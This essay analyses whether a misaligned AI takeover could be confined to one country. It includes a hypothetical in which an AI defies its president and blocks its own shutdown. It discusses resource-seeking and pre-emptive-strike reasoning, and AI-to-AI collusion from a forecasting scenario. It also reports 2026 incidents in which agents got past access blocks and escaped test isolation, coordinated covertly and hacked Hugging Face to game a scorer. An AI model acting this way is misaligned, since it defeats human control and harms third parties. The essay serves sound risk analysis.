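# Could a misaligned AI takeover stay inside one country?

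## What would it mean for an AI takeover to be confined to one country?

In an AI takeover, an artificial intelligence system gains decisive control of a state's police and army, its administration, and infrastructure such as power and communications, and the people who live there cannot take control back by their own means. The country where this happens is the captured state, whether or not a human ruler still appears to be in charge. No such takeover has happened, although AI agents have already intruded into computer networks in other countries. Claims about where a takeover would stop therefore rest on experiments, smaller incidents, earlier cases of cross-border disruption, and argument.

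The usual worry behind the idea is misalignment, in which an AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. This requires no malice. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well on some measure, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and the system can score well without having learned what they meant by the measure. The learned numbers, called model weights, fit in a file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Compute means the specialised chips, and the time on them, needed to train or run a model. Weights can cross a border over a network connection, while compute stays where it was built because it fills buildings and draws power from a grid.

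Loss of control is a broader term than takeover. It covers any situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system, though experts disagree about how severe the situation must be. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares the definitions in use. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes it as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review by experts from many countries, also requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". When a coding system wiped a company's production database against explicit instructions, the incident arguably met the European definition, but it clearly didn't meet the report's because users easily regained control. An AI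 takeover of one country would meet both definitions, at least for the people in that country.

### A ruler whose machines stop answering

In a hypothetical case, the president of a mid-sized country survives a coup attempt by his officers and decides to depend on fewer people. Over three years he hands police dispatch, a fleet of armed drones and most of the civil service's paperwork to one AI system, which its developers trained to keep recorded unrest low. It does this well. Then, under pressure from a trading partner, the president orders the release of a jailed opposition leader. The system confirms the order but keeps the prisoner in jail, because releasing him would bring crowds into the streets and raise recorded unrest. The president tells his technicians to switch the system off, but their passes no longer open the data centre, and a police unit detains them on orders that carry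 the president's own signature. Only the system can now command the drones, though the president still appears on television that evening as usual.

The AI was misaligned from the start because its goal, low recorded unrest, differed from what the president actually wanted. The president had lost control by the time the prisoner was not released, at the latest, and did not know it. The loss of control became a takeover when nobody in the country, including generals and crowds, could reverse it. That point would be hard to date, which is why Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem." Foreign governments might keep negotiating with the president for weeks afterward.

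### Where the premise comes from

The best-known argument for expecting a takeover to start in a state like this one comes from the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari. In *Nexus* (2024), his history of information networks, he observes that science fiction usually sets AI takeovers in democratic capitalist societies, because that is where its authors live, and argues that the weak spot in humanity's defences is probably the dictators. (Research has a similar habit. Stix and colleagues note that most of the literature on loss of control assumes events in the United States.)

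Harari argues that information in a dictatorship flows to one hub and decisions come out of the same hub, so whoever controls the person there controls the state. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with the magazine Noema, he notes that no democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, while generals, governors, wives and cousins assassinated, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. He also thinks autocrats are easy to manipulate because they tend to be paranoid. An AI that is good with language could influence them as court favourites did. A democracy has no equivalent single point of control. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, another interview, he points out that an AI that had learned to manipulate the American president might still face Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, large companies and campaigning organisations.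 Harari has said that the one thing still missing in authoritarian regimes is enough trust in the algorithm among the people higher up.

All of this rests on analogy with historical figures whose power was limited. A eunuch who controlled an emperor still needed soldiers and others to obey the emperor's orders, and a rival could have the eunuch killed. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a study of how small groups of humans might use AI to seize power, argues that even dictators today rely on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, and that sufficiently advanced AI could replace them. The study is concerned with a human usurper who has a loyal machine workforce, but the same automation would serve a misaligned AI at least as well. Harari's route therefore looks strongest where a ruler has both come to trust an AI and used it to replace the people who could otherwise have refused orders.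 With trust alone, the AI would be an adviser and would not yet have taken over.

The history Harari relies on also gives dictators a strong reason to be careful. Men who have spent their careers watching for overly powerful subordinates might be the least likely to install one. Harari partly accepts this, since he advises autocrats not to rush to embrace AI. SuperSummary's *Nexus*, a study guide to his book, says he offers the scenario as a warning, not a prediction. It also says he thinks institutions strong enough to restrain the AI would restrain the ruler too. That seems right, and it means a dictator can distrust the AI and still have nobody independent to check it, so his suspicion protects less than one would hope.

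Harari writes that if even a few dictators trust AI, the consequences could be far-reaching "for the whole of humanity". People who picture a takeover in one country with a free world looking on follow his account of where it starts but leave out these wider consequences. According to SuperSummary, Harari also speculates in the book about a "Silicon Curtain" that would divide the world into an American and a Chinese digital sphere with incompatible software and hardware. The incompatibility could slow an AI's spread from one sphere to the other, but each sphere would hold dozens of countries, so a takeover that stopped at the curtain would still have spread well beyond one country.

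### Why the usual classes fit badly

Harari asks where a takeover begins, but researchers who classify losses of control mostly sort them by how bad they are. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 with enough detail to estimate economic damage. They placed these on two axes, severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it is under way), and derived three classes from the result.

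- Deviation is harm or inconvenience that people can stop easily, with damage below about $1.4 billion. The threshold is an American government figure for a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. The wiped database belongs here, and none of the 12 scenarios does.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering. People can contain it, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight scenarios fall in this class.
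- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent and affects humanity as a whole, with extinction as the main example. The other four scenarios fall here.

Suppose the president's country has thirty million people and never gets free. The takeover would not belong to the strict class, because billions of people elsewhere would still govern themselves, even though the loss for the thirty million is about as persistent as a loss can be. Measured by total damage, it would probably count as bounded. But a bounded event is also one that people can contain, and "contain" could mean either keeping the AI behind a border or ending its rule inside the country. Keeping it behind the border might satisfy the neighbours, but it would not satisfy the thirty million.

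The classes fit a one-country takeover even less well because of how they were derived. Stix and colleagues found persistence hard to express in money, so they used the same damage estimate for both axes. Every scenario on their graph therefore lies along one diagonal, from mild and brief to total and permanent. An event that is permanent for a few people and absent for everyone else belongs off the diagonal, where no scenario can fall under this method. They acknowledge that economic damage may not be the perfect proxy and that the boundaries are inexact.

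Their account mentions geography only in passing. In a footnote, they allow that a war escalated by an AI might stay "geographically constrained". Elsewhere they say that strict loss of control, though it reaches all nations, could start in only one or a few, so every nation has a stake in what happens in the others. On that reading, a takeover of one country might be an early stage of strict loss of control, the worst class, at a point when no one yet knows whether it will spread.

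### Three senses of confinement

An AI takeover is confined to one country if the AI's control stops at the border of the state it has captured. People who call a takeover confined could mean at least three different situations.

A takeover is strictly confined to one country if the AI has no copies running abroad and no influence there. This standard is extremely hard to meet, because an ordinary country has embassies, trading companies, broadcasters, and emigrants with relatives at home, and an AI that controls the government inherits all of these ties. If an ambassador delivers one message that the AI drafted, and it changes a foreign minister's mind, the takeover is no longer strictly confined. Only a country that was nearly sealed off before the takeover, or that its neighbours sealed off almost at once, could meet the standard.

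The middle sense allows the AI some copies and some influence abroad, so long as it controls nothing decisive there. Copies might run on rented servers in two neighbouring countries, and a few hundred fake accounts might praise the president in a third. Police in those countries could shut down the servers and accounts if they found them. Even if they never did, those countries would still control their own power stations, ministries and armies.

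A takeover is confined in the loose sense when the AI has serious leverage abroad but other governments can still act freely. Suppose a neighbour buys a third of its electricity from the captured state. The AI, working through the president's foreign ministry, threatens a winter of blackouts, and the neighbour drops its plan for sanctions. That is a real loss, but powerful governments already do this kind of thing to weaker ones. The takeover is still loosely confined because the neighbour's parliament could have voted for sanctions and the country would have got through the winter. Once a foreign government cannot refuse the AI and survive, confinement has failed in every sense.

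A takeover that meets the strict standard also meets the other two, so loose confinement is at least as likely as strict confinement, and may be much more likely. If they use different standards, one person can say that a takeover would almost certainly spread and another that it would probably stay in one country, even when both are describing the president's country with its rented servers and electricity exports. The later sections therefore specify which standard applies.

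### Four channels and some arithmetic

An AI in control of a state could extend its power abroad through four channels. It could break into foreign computer networks, get copies of itself running in other countries, or exploit other countries' dependence on the captured state's exports. It could also run influence operations, which are organised and usually concealed efforts to change what people elsewhere believe or do. The takeover would stay confined to one country only if all four channels stayed closed.

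Some illustrative numbers show how much this matters. Nobody has measured the real ones. Give each channel a 20% chance of opening, and so an 80% chance of staying shut. If the four are independent, meaning that news about one tells you nothing about the others, the chance that all of them stay shut is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

or about 41%. Each channel on its own will probably hold, and confinement will probably fail. To reach a 90% chance of confinement on the same assumption, each channel could have no more than about a 2.6% chance of opening.

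That sum depends heavily on the assumption that the channels are independent. If either all four open or none does, there is really one risk, and the chance of confinement is 80%. If no two ever open together, the four 20% chances add up to 80%, which leaves 20% for confinement. With 20% per channel, the chance of confinement can therefore be anywhere from 20% to 80%, depending on how the channels are related.

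The four channels are probably related, because a highly capable AI would be better at opening all of them, and one with no use for the outside world would try none. Suppose the AI is equally likely to be strong, with a 35% chance of opening each channel, or weak, with a 5% chance. The average chance per channel is still 20%, but the chance of confinement rises from 41% to about 50%, because the breakouts are concentrated in the strong case. Substitution would have the opposite effect. An AI that needs only one route could focus on whichever its opponents had guarded least, so blocking three would raise the odds on the fourth. Common causes seem to matter more than substitution, which would put the chance of confinement somewhat above 41% on these numbers, but that is a judgement the arithmetic cannot settle.

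The result also depends on what counts as an open channel. A single hidden copy on a foreign server violates strict confinement but barely affects loose confinement. If each of four independent channels had a 60% chance of being open by the strict standard and a 5% chance by the loose one, the chance of confinement would be about 3% in the strict sense and 81% in the loose sense.

The estimate also depends on the period the 20% chance covers. If it is the chance per year, and the years are independent, the chance of confinement falls from 41% after one year to 17% after two and 7% after three. Assuming independence is probably too pessimistic, since whatever kept a channel from spreading the takeover for two years may continue to do so, and other countries would be working to close it. But the multiplication may also be too optimistic, because it treats each channel as either open or shut,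 and several partly open channels could together let the takeover spread. A neighbouring country that could withstand a power cut, a hostile campaign in its newspapers or an intrusion into its banks might not withstand all three in the same month.

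## Would an AI that controlled one state have reason to reach beyond it?

An AI that controls a state could have a motive to act abroad whether or not it has the ability. It might be able to break into foreign networks but have no use for them, or it might badly need something abroad but have no way to get it. Having a motive here means only that acting abroad would give the AI a better chance of achieving its aim. Claims about motive rest on argument, helped by a well-developed theory of why human states fight.

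### More resources and fewer threats

The usual argument for expecting a motive began with a chess-playing robot in Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. The robot can't play chess once someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. More computing power would improve its play, so it also has a reason to get more. Omohundro concluded that unless its designers had been very careful, a sufficiently powerful robot of this kind would break into other machines, copy itself and take resources regardless of who got hurt. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), from his website, adds that a system can use resources for longer if it acquires them early, and that holding them keeps others from using them.

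The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into a general thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He first argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final aim, so nobody should assume that a clever AI will come to value kindness or restraint. He then argues that a few intermediate goals would help with a wide range of final aims, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He calls this instrumental convergence. The goals he lists include staying in existence, keeping one's final aims unchanged, reasoning better, and acquiring better technology and more resources. On this view, even an AI whose only final aim is to calculate decimals of pi would often have reason to gather unlimited resources and eliminate potential threats.

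According to the argument, an AI that has captured a state has to keep running in its present form to go on serving any aim that extends into the future. Most aims are also easier to achieve with more compute, energy, materials and money. Unless the captured state is one of the largest, other countries hold nearly all of the world's supply of these. They also have armies, saboteurs and AI systems that could end the AI's rule. So whatever its aim, the AI probably has something to gain by taking what foreigners own and weakening what they could use against it.

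Bostrom made the strongest version of this claim, that an agent would acquire resources without limit, about a "singleton", a superintelligent agent with no serious rivals that can set policy for the whole world. He allowed that an agent with no easy way to get resources may find them not worth the effort, and that the presence of other powerful agents complicates the reasoning in ways nobody fully understood. An AI that controls one country out of nearly two hundred is much closer to that last case than to a singleton.

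### Useful to have, costly to get

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes the claim that resources would be useful to an AI from the claim that it would be rational for the AI to pursue them. Only the second claim predicts what the AI would do. Gallow uses himself as an example of the difference. A billion dollars would help most people with most of their plans, yet few try to become billionaires, because trying would take up their lives and they would probably fail.

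Gallow tests the second claim with decision theory. He imagines a perfectly rational AI with desires picked at random from all possible desires, so that no outcome is more likely than any other to satisfy it. Given any two actions, such an AI is as likely to prefer one as the other, so if its only choices were to stay inside the border or cross it, it would be equally likely to do either.

With more than two options some biases do appear. The AI favours actions with more certain results, for a slightly odd reason. It rates an action by averaging how much it likes each possible outcome, weighted by probability, and an average over many outcomes tends to come out middling. An action with one sure outcome is therefore more likely to be the best on the list (and also the worst). If the desires follow a normal distribution, the spread of an action's possible ratings is proportional to

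√(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

where the p's are the probabilities of its outcomes. A sure thing scores 1, and an even split over four outcomes scores 0.5. The effect can be modest. In one of Gallow's illustrations the AI chooses among three actions with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%.

He also finds a bias towards actions that leave more choices open later. If an AI can take one prize now or wait and choose from nine others, the first prize will be its favourite only one time in ten, so it will usually wait. In many simple cases he finds a bias towards an AI keeping its current desires, but he finds no general bias towards survival, resources or technology.

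These biases give an AI that controls one state reasons both to expand and to stay within its borders. The preference for certainty favours staying, because the result of attacking a neighbour depends on how dozens of governments react. Holding more territory might keep more options open, which favours expansion. Foreign engineers who could get in and retrain the AI threaten its current desires, which is another reason to act abroad, although a well-guarded data centre might be enough to keep them out.

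Other philosophers dispute different steps in the argument. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and criticizes the existing ones. These objections concern what a rational agent must do. An AI that had picked up a habit of resisting interference during training would keep resisting regardless of what rationality required.

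Random desires are a fair test of what rationality alone implies, but an AI that has taken over a country is not a random draw, because its takeover is evidence about its aims. Suppose that 10% of misaligned AIs have grasping aims, and that these are nine times as likely as the others to seize a state. Then half of the AIs that have seized one are grasping, since 0.1 × 9 equals 0.9 × 1. The figures are invented, but by the same reasoning, an AI in charge of a country is probably more likely to want things abroad than Gallow's imaginary one. How much more likely depends on whether a modest aim could also lead to a takeover, as the case of the president's AI suggests it could.

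### Aims that stop at the border

In Gallow's example, an agent whose aim is to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to expand, because stockpiling resources would only delay the milk. An AI that runs a police force and a civil service is unlikely to have an aim it can achieve so quickly, because that work never finishes, but it could easily have one limited to its own country.

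The president's system tries to keep unrest low in one country's records. Taking a foreign province would not improve its score and might bring unrest of its own. The system might even need much less than a country. Omohundro pointed out that a chess robot meant to maximise the stored count of its wins could raise the number and stop playing. Similarly, a system that aims only to reduce recorded unrest could write zeros into the police database, and would then need only the database and the electricity to run it.

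Bostrom argues that an AI that cared about only one small region could still use outside resources to defend it and to find better ways to run it. Even an AI that aimed to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check and recheck that it had made 32. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but the AI would continue as long as checking had no downside that mattered to it and it had nothing better to do.

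When an AI is almost certain that it has met its aim, the risk of seizing more resources abroad usually outweighs the gain. Suppose it is 99.9% sure. Using foreign data centres to check further could raise that by at most a tenth of a percentage point, so seizing them would be foolish if it carried even a 1% risk of a war that undid everything. Renting them might still be worthwhile, and would also extend the AI's operations beyond the border. If an aim is local or can be completely satisfied, wanting more resources is therefore a weak motive for reaching abroad. Fear of interference remains a strong one, because someone could still undo what the AI has achieved, for example by bombing the building that holds its database.

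### To stay put or to gamble

Suppose that foreign powers have a 5% chance each year of intervening and ending the AI's rule, and that the AI needs to last 20 years. If it stays inside its border and the years are independent, its chance of lasting is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

or about 36%. Suppose it could instead try to remove the threat, perhaps by disabling its main rivals' armed forces, with a 50% chance of success and certain destruction if it fails. The gamble looks better. If the annual risk were 1%, staying put would give 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, and the AI would do much better at home. The two options are equal at an annual risk of about 3.4%. All of these numbers are illustrative.

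The comparison assumes a successful gamble ends the danger for good. If a 2% annual risk remained afterwards, from countries the attack missed or rebels in those it hit, the gamble would give a chance of only 0.5 × 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33, slightly worse than staying put.

The AI could also wait. If five years of preparation would raise the gamble's odds from 50% to 70%, waiting and then striking would succeed with probability 0.95⁵ × 0.7 ≈ 0.54, compared with 0.5 for striking at once. Peace with other countries in the early years would therefore be weak evidence about the AI's intentions. If foreign countries were catching up and the odds were getting worse, the AI would have reason to hurry.

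The threat of foreign intervention can make the AI either more or less likely to attack. Suppose the annual risk of intervention is 1% and an attack has a 60% chance of working. The AI stays put, because doing so gives it an 82% chance of avoiding intervention for 20 years. Its neighbours don't know this, so they build up their forces and draw up plans to strike. This cuts an attack's chance of success to 40%, but it also raises the annual risk of intervention to 5%, which cuts the AI's chance of avoiding intervention for 20 years to 36%. The AI now has more reason to attack, even though an attack is less likely to succeed than before, because 40% is better than 36%.

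The neighbours could avoid this by promising to retaliate only if attacked, which is roughly how nuclear deterrence works. Unlike a standing plan to sabotage the AI's data centres whatever it does, such a promise makes the gamble worse without making it more dangerous for the AI to stay at home. But it would work only if the AI believed it, and it would leave the thirty million people in the president's country under the AI's control.

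### Why the two sides might fail to make a deal

War destroys things that both sides would like to keep, so both could gain by agreeing beforehand on roughly what the fighting would have decided. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, built his account of war between human states on this observation. In his example two players can divide $100 if they agree on how. Otherwise each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if side A would win with probability p, and fighting would cost the two sides c_A and c_B as shares of the prize, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between

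p − c_A and p + c_B.

An AI that controlled one state might find much to agree on with neighbouring states. The AI could stay out of foreign networks, and the neighbours could keep trading with it and stop sabotaging it. Agreement would be easier if the AI's aims were limited to its own state, because the neighbours would have to give up less.

Fearon's result assumes that neither side would rather gamble on getting everything than take a sure share of the same average value. He thinks most leaders meet this condition, with Hitler as a possible exception. An AI might not meet it. If its aim required most of the planet's compute, a guaranteed half might be almost worthless to it, and it would then prefer the gamble.

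Fearon gives two main reasons why rational states sometimes fight anyway. One is that each side has private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. If both players in the $100 game are sure of winning, each values fighting at $80 and no split can satisfy both. In 1904 Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had a fifty-fifty chance. Japan could not easily correct the Russians, partly because revealing how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

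An AI would face the same problem more acutely. If its strength came from flaws it had found in foreign software, proving that it knew about them would let the owners fix them. Neighbouring states might not even know they were dealing with an AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, points out that a company chief who seizes power with a loyal AI looks basically the same from outside as one whose AI is using him and will later turn on him. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether an AI controlled a president who still appeared on television every evening.

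The other reason is that nobody can enforce a promise between states. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. If each side loses the equivalent of 20% of the prize by fighting, and whoever attacks first wins 75% of the time, then each needs at least 55% of the prize to accept peace. Those shares add up to 110%, so no split satisfies both. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages this large have caused many wars by themselves. He thinks first-strike advantages more often leave less room for a deal, which makes other disputes more dangerous. Cyber operations may come closer to the extreme case, because a secret software flaw is most useful before the other side learns of it.

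A side that is growing stronger has even more trouble making credible promises. A neighbour that accepts a fair split today has to trust the AI not to demand more once it has better weapons, and an AI that can run more copies of itself with each new shipment of chips might grow faster than any state has. *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War*, an essay that applies Fearon's account to governments racing to build superintelligence, argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. A government watching a captured state pull ahead would face much the same choice about whether to attack first.

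Whether the AI keeps running looks like an issue the two sides cannot divide. Fearon treats indivisible issues as a possible but weak cause of war, because side payments or lotteries can usually divide them. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that they are really commitment problems, which seems right for an AI. Foreign governments could offer to keep the police database at zero forever if the AI let them switch it off, but once it was off it could not enforce the deal.

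Self-Aware Systems (2009), an early post on Omohundro's website, is more hopeful. It suggests that posing hard problems is easier than solving them, so a weaker party could make itself so complicated to fight that a stronger one would rather live alongside it. This is speculative, and the post does not specify which party would be weaker.

### Deals between AIs

An AI that could not make a deal with foreign governments might still make one with a foreign AI. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the same forecasting group, describes such a deal in one of its two endings. An American company's AI, Agent-5, wins the trust of the United States government while secretly pursuing its own goals. A Chinese AI recognises what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same given the chance. Their goals differ, but they agree to support each other against the humans. Each persuades its own country's military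 that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and so gains control of more factories and arms. In 2029 the AIs propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both. Consensus-1 serves a compromise between the two AIs, though people believe it will serve both nations, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

The successor is supposed to solve the commitment problem. Each country moves its chips to the new system in stages while the other watches. If one side cheated when the change was 30% complete, it would have to fight the 30% of its own machines that already obeyed the treaty, along with all of its opponent's. The critique *AI-2027 Response* objects that an AI's values may be so tangled with the rest of its structure that nobody could extract them and build them into a successor in a reasonable time. The AIs might then prefer to fight,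 or to gamble on which of them survives.

*AI 2027* is a scenario, so it gives no evidence that real AIs would cooperate, and its writers say they are not particularly attached to this version of events. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a 2026 follow-up written with the group's help, also has an American and a Chinese AI join forces, but it borrows its characters and much of its setting from the original, so its agreement with *AI 2027* adds little evidence. Still, the two scenarios describe an easily overlooked way for an AI that held one state to gain power abroad, which is to make a deal with an AI that was already influential there. A similar deal could also keep it within its own state, if each AI agreed to leave the other's country alone.

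People could try to make peace worth more to the AI. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, proposes giving AIs the rights to own property, make contracts and sue when harmed. They argue that without these rights, an AI and the people who may switch it off at any moment each have a reason to strike first. If the AI could keep what it earned and rely on its contracts, both sides would gain from repeated trade and would lose those gains if either attacked.

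The proposal looks more promising before a takeover than after one. An AI that could earn its own compute might have less reason to seize a state. Once it controls a state, it can already own property and sign contracts in the state's name, and it appoints the judges. It still lacks safety from foreign governments, and they could revoke any right they granted it. The proposal would also work only if trade remained more valuable to the AI than conquest, which is doubtful if the AI can make most of what people sell. And if foreign governments recognised its property, they would also be recognising its control of the country, which would not help the thirty million people who live there.

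### Narrow tasks that cross borders

An AI can do harm abroad even if it does not want to expand. Omohundro's hypothetical chess robot breaks into computers to serve its goal of playing chess, and real AI agents have already entered foreign networks without state backing. An agent looks for obstacles to its goal, and on a network those may be in another country.

Suppose the president's system has worked out that the risk of intervention is low and that it should stay at home. An exiled journalist broadcasts every Thursday night from a rented server in a neighbouring country, and recorded unrest rises on those nights, so the system takes the server offline. It does not want the neighbour's territory, and the takeover is still confined by the middle or loose standard. But the server also handles bookings for a regional hospital, and on Friday morning the staff there cannot tell which patients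 are due for surgery.

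## Could it break into computer networks in other countries?

When the president's system took the exile's server offline, it harmed a neighbouring country without gaining any power over it. A cyber operation can have three results. The intruder may gain access, which lets it read and copy what is on a network. It may cause disruption by stopping the network or damaging the machinery it runs. Or it may gain lasting control and keep giving orders after the owners have noticed it and tried to remove it. Only lasting control, over things like power stations, police dispatch and weapons, would extend a takeover to another country. Access and disruption could still weaken resistance to a takeover, for example if the AI read a neighbour's defence plans or froze its banks the week its parliament voted on sanctions.

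In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' networks, including at least one in another country. States have used cyberattacks to cause disruption in other countries for more than fifteen years, but nobody has yet taken lasting control of a country through its computers.

### One agent and an Australian website

In June 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was using an internal agent to research medical spending, without the safeguards usual in its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian eastern time on 19 June,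 and retrieved both public and non-public data. The AI Incident Database, which gives the date as 18 June, records that the agent had got past repeated access blocks.

The damage was small. OpenAI told the Australian government that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or passwords, deleted anything, or arranged to get back in later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there had been no "broader compromises" (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, listed three other government systems as potentially compromised. OpenAI's *How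 we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for unauthorised access to more than one government website.

The response was slow. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs, but OpenAI only emailed a government inbox for security tips on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Staff read the email the next day, and Albanese made the breach public on 23 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the breach the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

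The agent was looking for health figures and breached an Australian server because some of them were stored there. It was not targeting Australia. The border did not slow it down, and the Australian government learned of the breach only because the agent's developer emailed to report it. An AI that had captured a state would have no reason to report its breaches to other governments.

On the other hand, a website for publishing statistics is about the easiest government system to reach from abroad, and entering it gave the agent no influence over hospitals or payments. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department, similarly found the breach less significant for its immediate effects than for what it revealed about how prepared the government was. Officials had tested their procedures against deliberate attackers,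 and these procedures did not suit an intruder that nobody had sent.

### Seven hundred agents at Hugging Face

Three weeks after the Medicare breach, a much larger group of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers around the world. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into software through one particular flaw and bring back a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal system, and later a way out to the internet.

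OpenAI let outside investigators from two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack, dividing up the work and taking assignments from a few coordinators. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and one carried on after noting that it was "arguably unauthorized".

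Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read a paper describing the test and concluded that the scorer would check their records and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and scored full marks.

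They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data, and gained administrator-level access to several groups of machines, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026) lists five customer datasets, a database and some code repositories among what they reached. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign that they tampered with its public models and datasets, and its published software was clean.

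Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, about two days after they first ran commands on its servers. Many had already stopped by then, probably because some outside process had ended their runs. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. The next day, OpenAI got in touch as an ordinary customer worried about its own data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

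Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a security alert on 27 June about agents moving through OpenAI's network. The staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. In early July OpenAI rebuilt the internal system where the agents had been leaving messages. The rebuild happened to wipe the message board, but agents had a new one running by 8 July.

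The investigators had a limited view of the attack. They spent six days at OpenAI, could not query the main model involved, and depended on OpenAI for the data, although it gave them about 1,300 full transcripts. The extent of the break-in was outside their remit, so the account of how far the agents got comes from the two companies. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them. Their account of the attacking agents' motive is still fairly secure, because the agents discussed the scorer at length in messages and reasoning that people could check, but the finer details are less certain.

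Hugging Face, like OpenAI, is an American company, so the attack is less relevant to national borders than the Medicare breach. It is still relevant to confinement, because the agents got past the barrier OpenAI had built around them even though OpenAI owned the machines, wrote the rules of the test and could read the agents' reasoning. Foreign governments trying to contain an AI that ran a state would have none of those advantages.

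Neither incident comes close to a takeover. The agents were trying to get health statistics and test scores, and made no attempt to govern anyone. They also ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them once it understood what was happening. A country under attack from a captured state could remove the intruders from its own networks, but it could not shut them down at the source, so they could keep coming back.

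### How earlier attacks spread

Governments found long before AI agents could do this sort of work that an attack on one country's computers rarely stays there. The Stuxnet worm, which came to light in 2010 and which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, targeted only the machines that enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran. It destroyed about a thousand of them. By that September, the security firm Symantec had counted roughly 100,000 infected computers in more than 155 countries. About 60% of the computers were in Iran. The rest were almost unharmed, because the worm's creators had designed it to act only when it found equipment arranged like that at Natanz.

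On 27 June 2017 Russian military intelligence released the NotPetya malware in Ukraine through a tampered update to a popular accounting program. It spread to other countries through the networks of international companies with offices in Ukraine. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers, and the White House later put the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion. Russia's state oil company, Rosneft, was among the victims. The attackers evidently could not keep the damage inside Ukraine, or did not care to.

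But NotPetya gave Russia no control over the companies it hit, or over Ukraine. It destroyed so much data on the infected computers that nobody could control them, including the people who had released it. An attacker who wants to govern through a network has to keep it running, which gives its owners time to find the intruder.

Isolation does not necessarily stop a country's hackers from breaking into networks abroad. Few countries have as little trade or travel as North Korea, and almost none of its citizens can use the internet. Yet its hackers stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, their highest annual total up to then, according to Chainalysis, a company that traces such payments. About $1.5 billion of that came from one theft from the Dubai-based exchange Bybit, which the FBI blamed on North Korea. Chainalysis attributes at least $6.75 billion in thefts to North Korean hackers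 through 2025.

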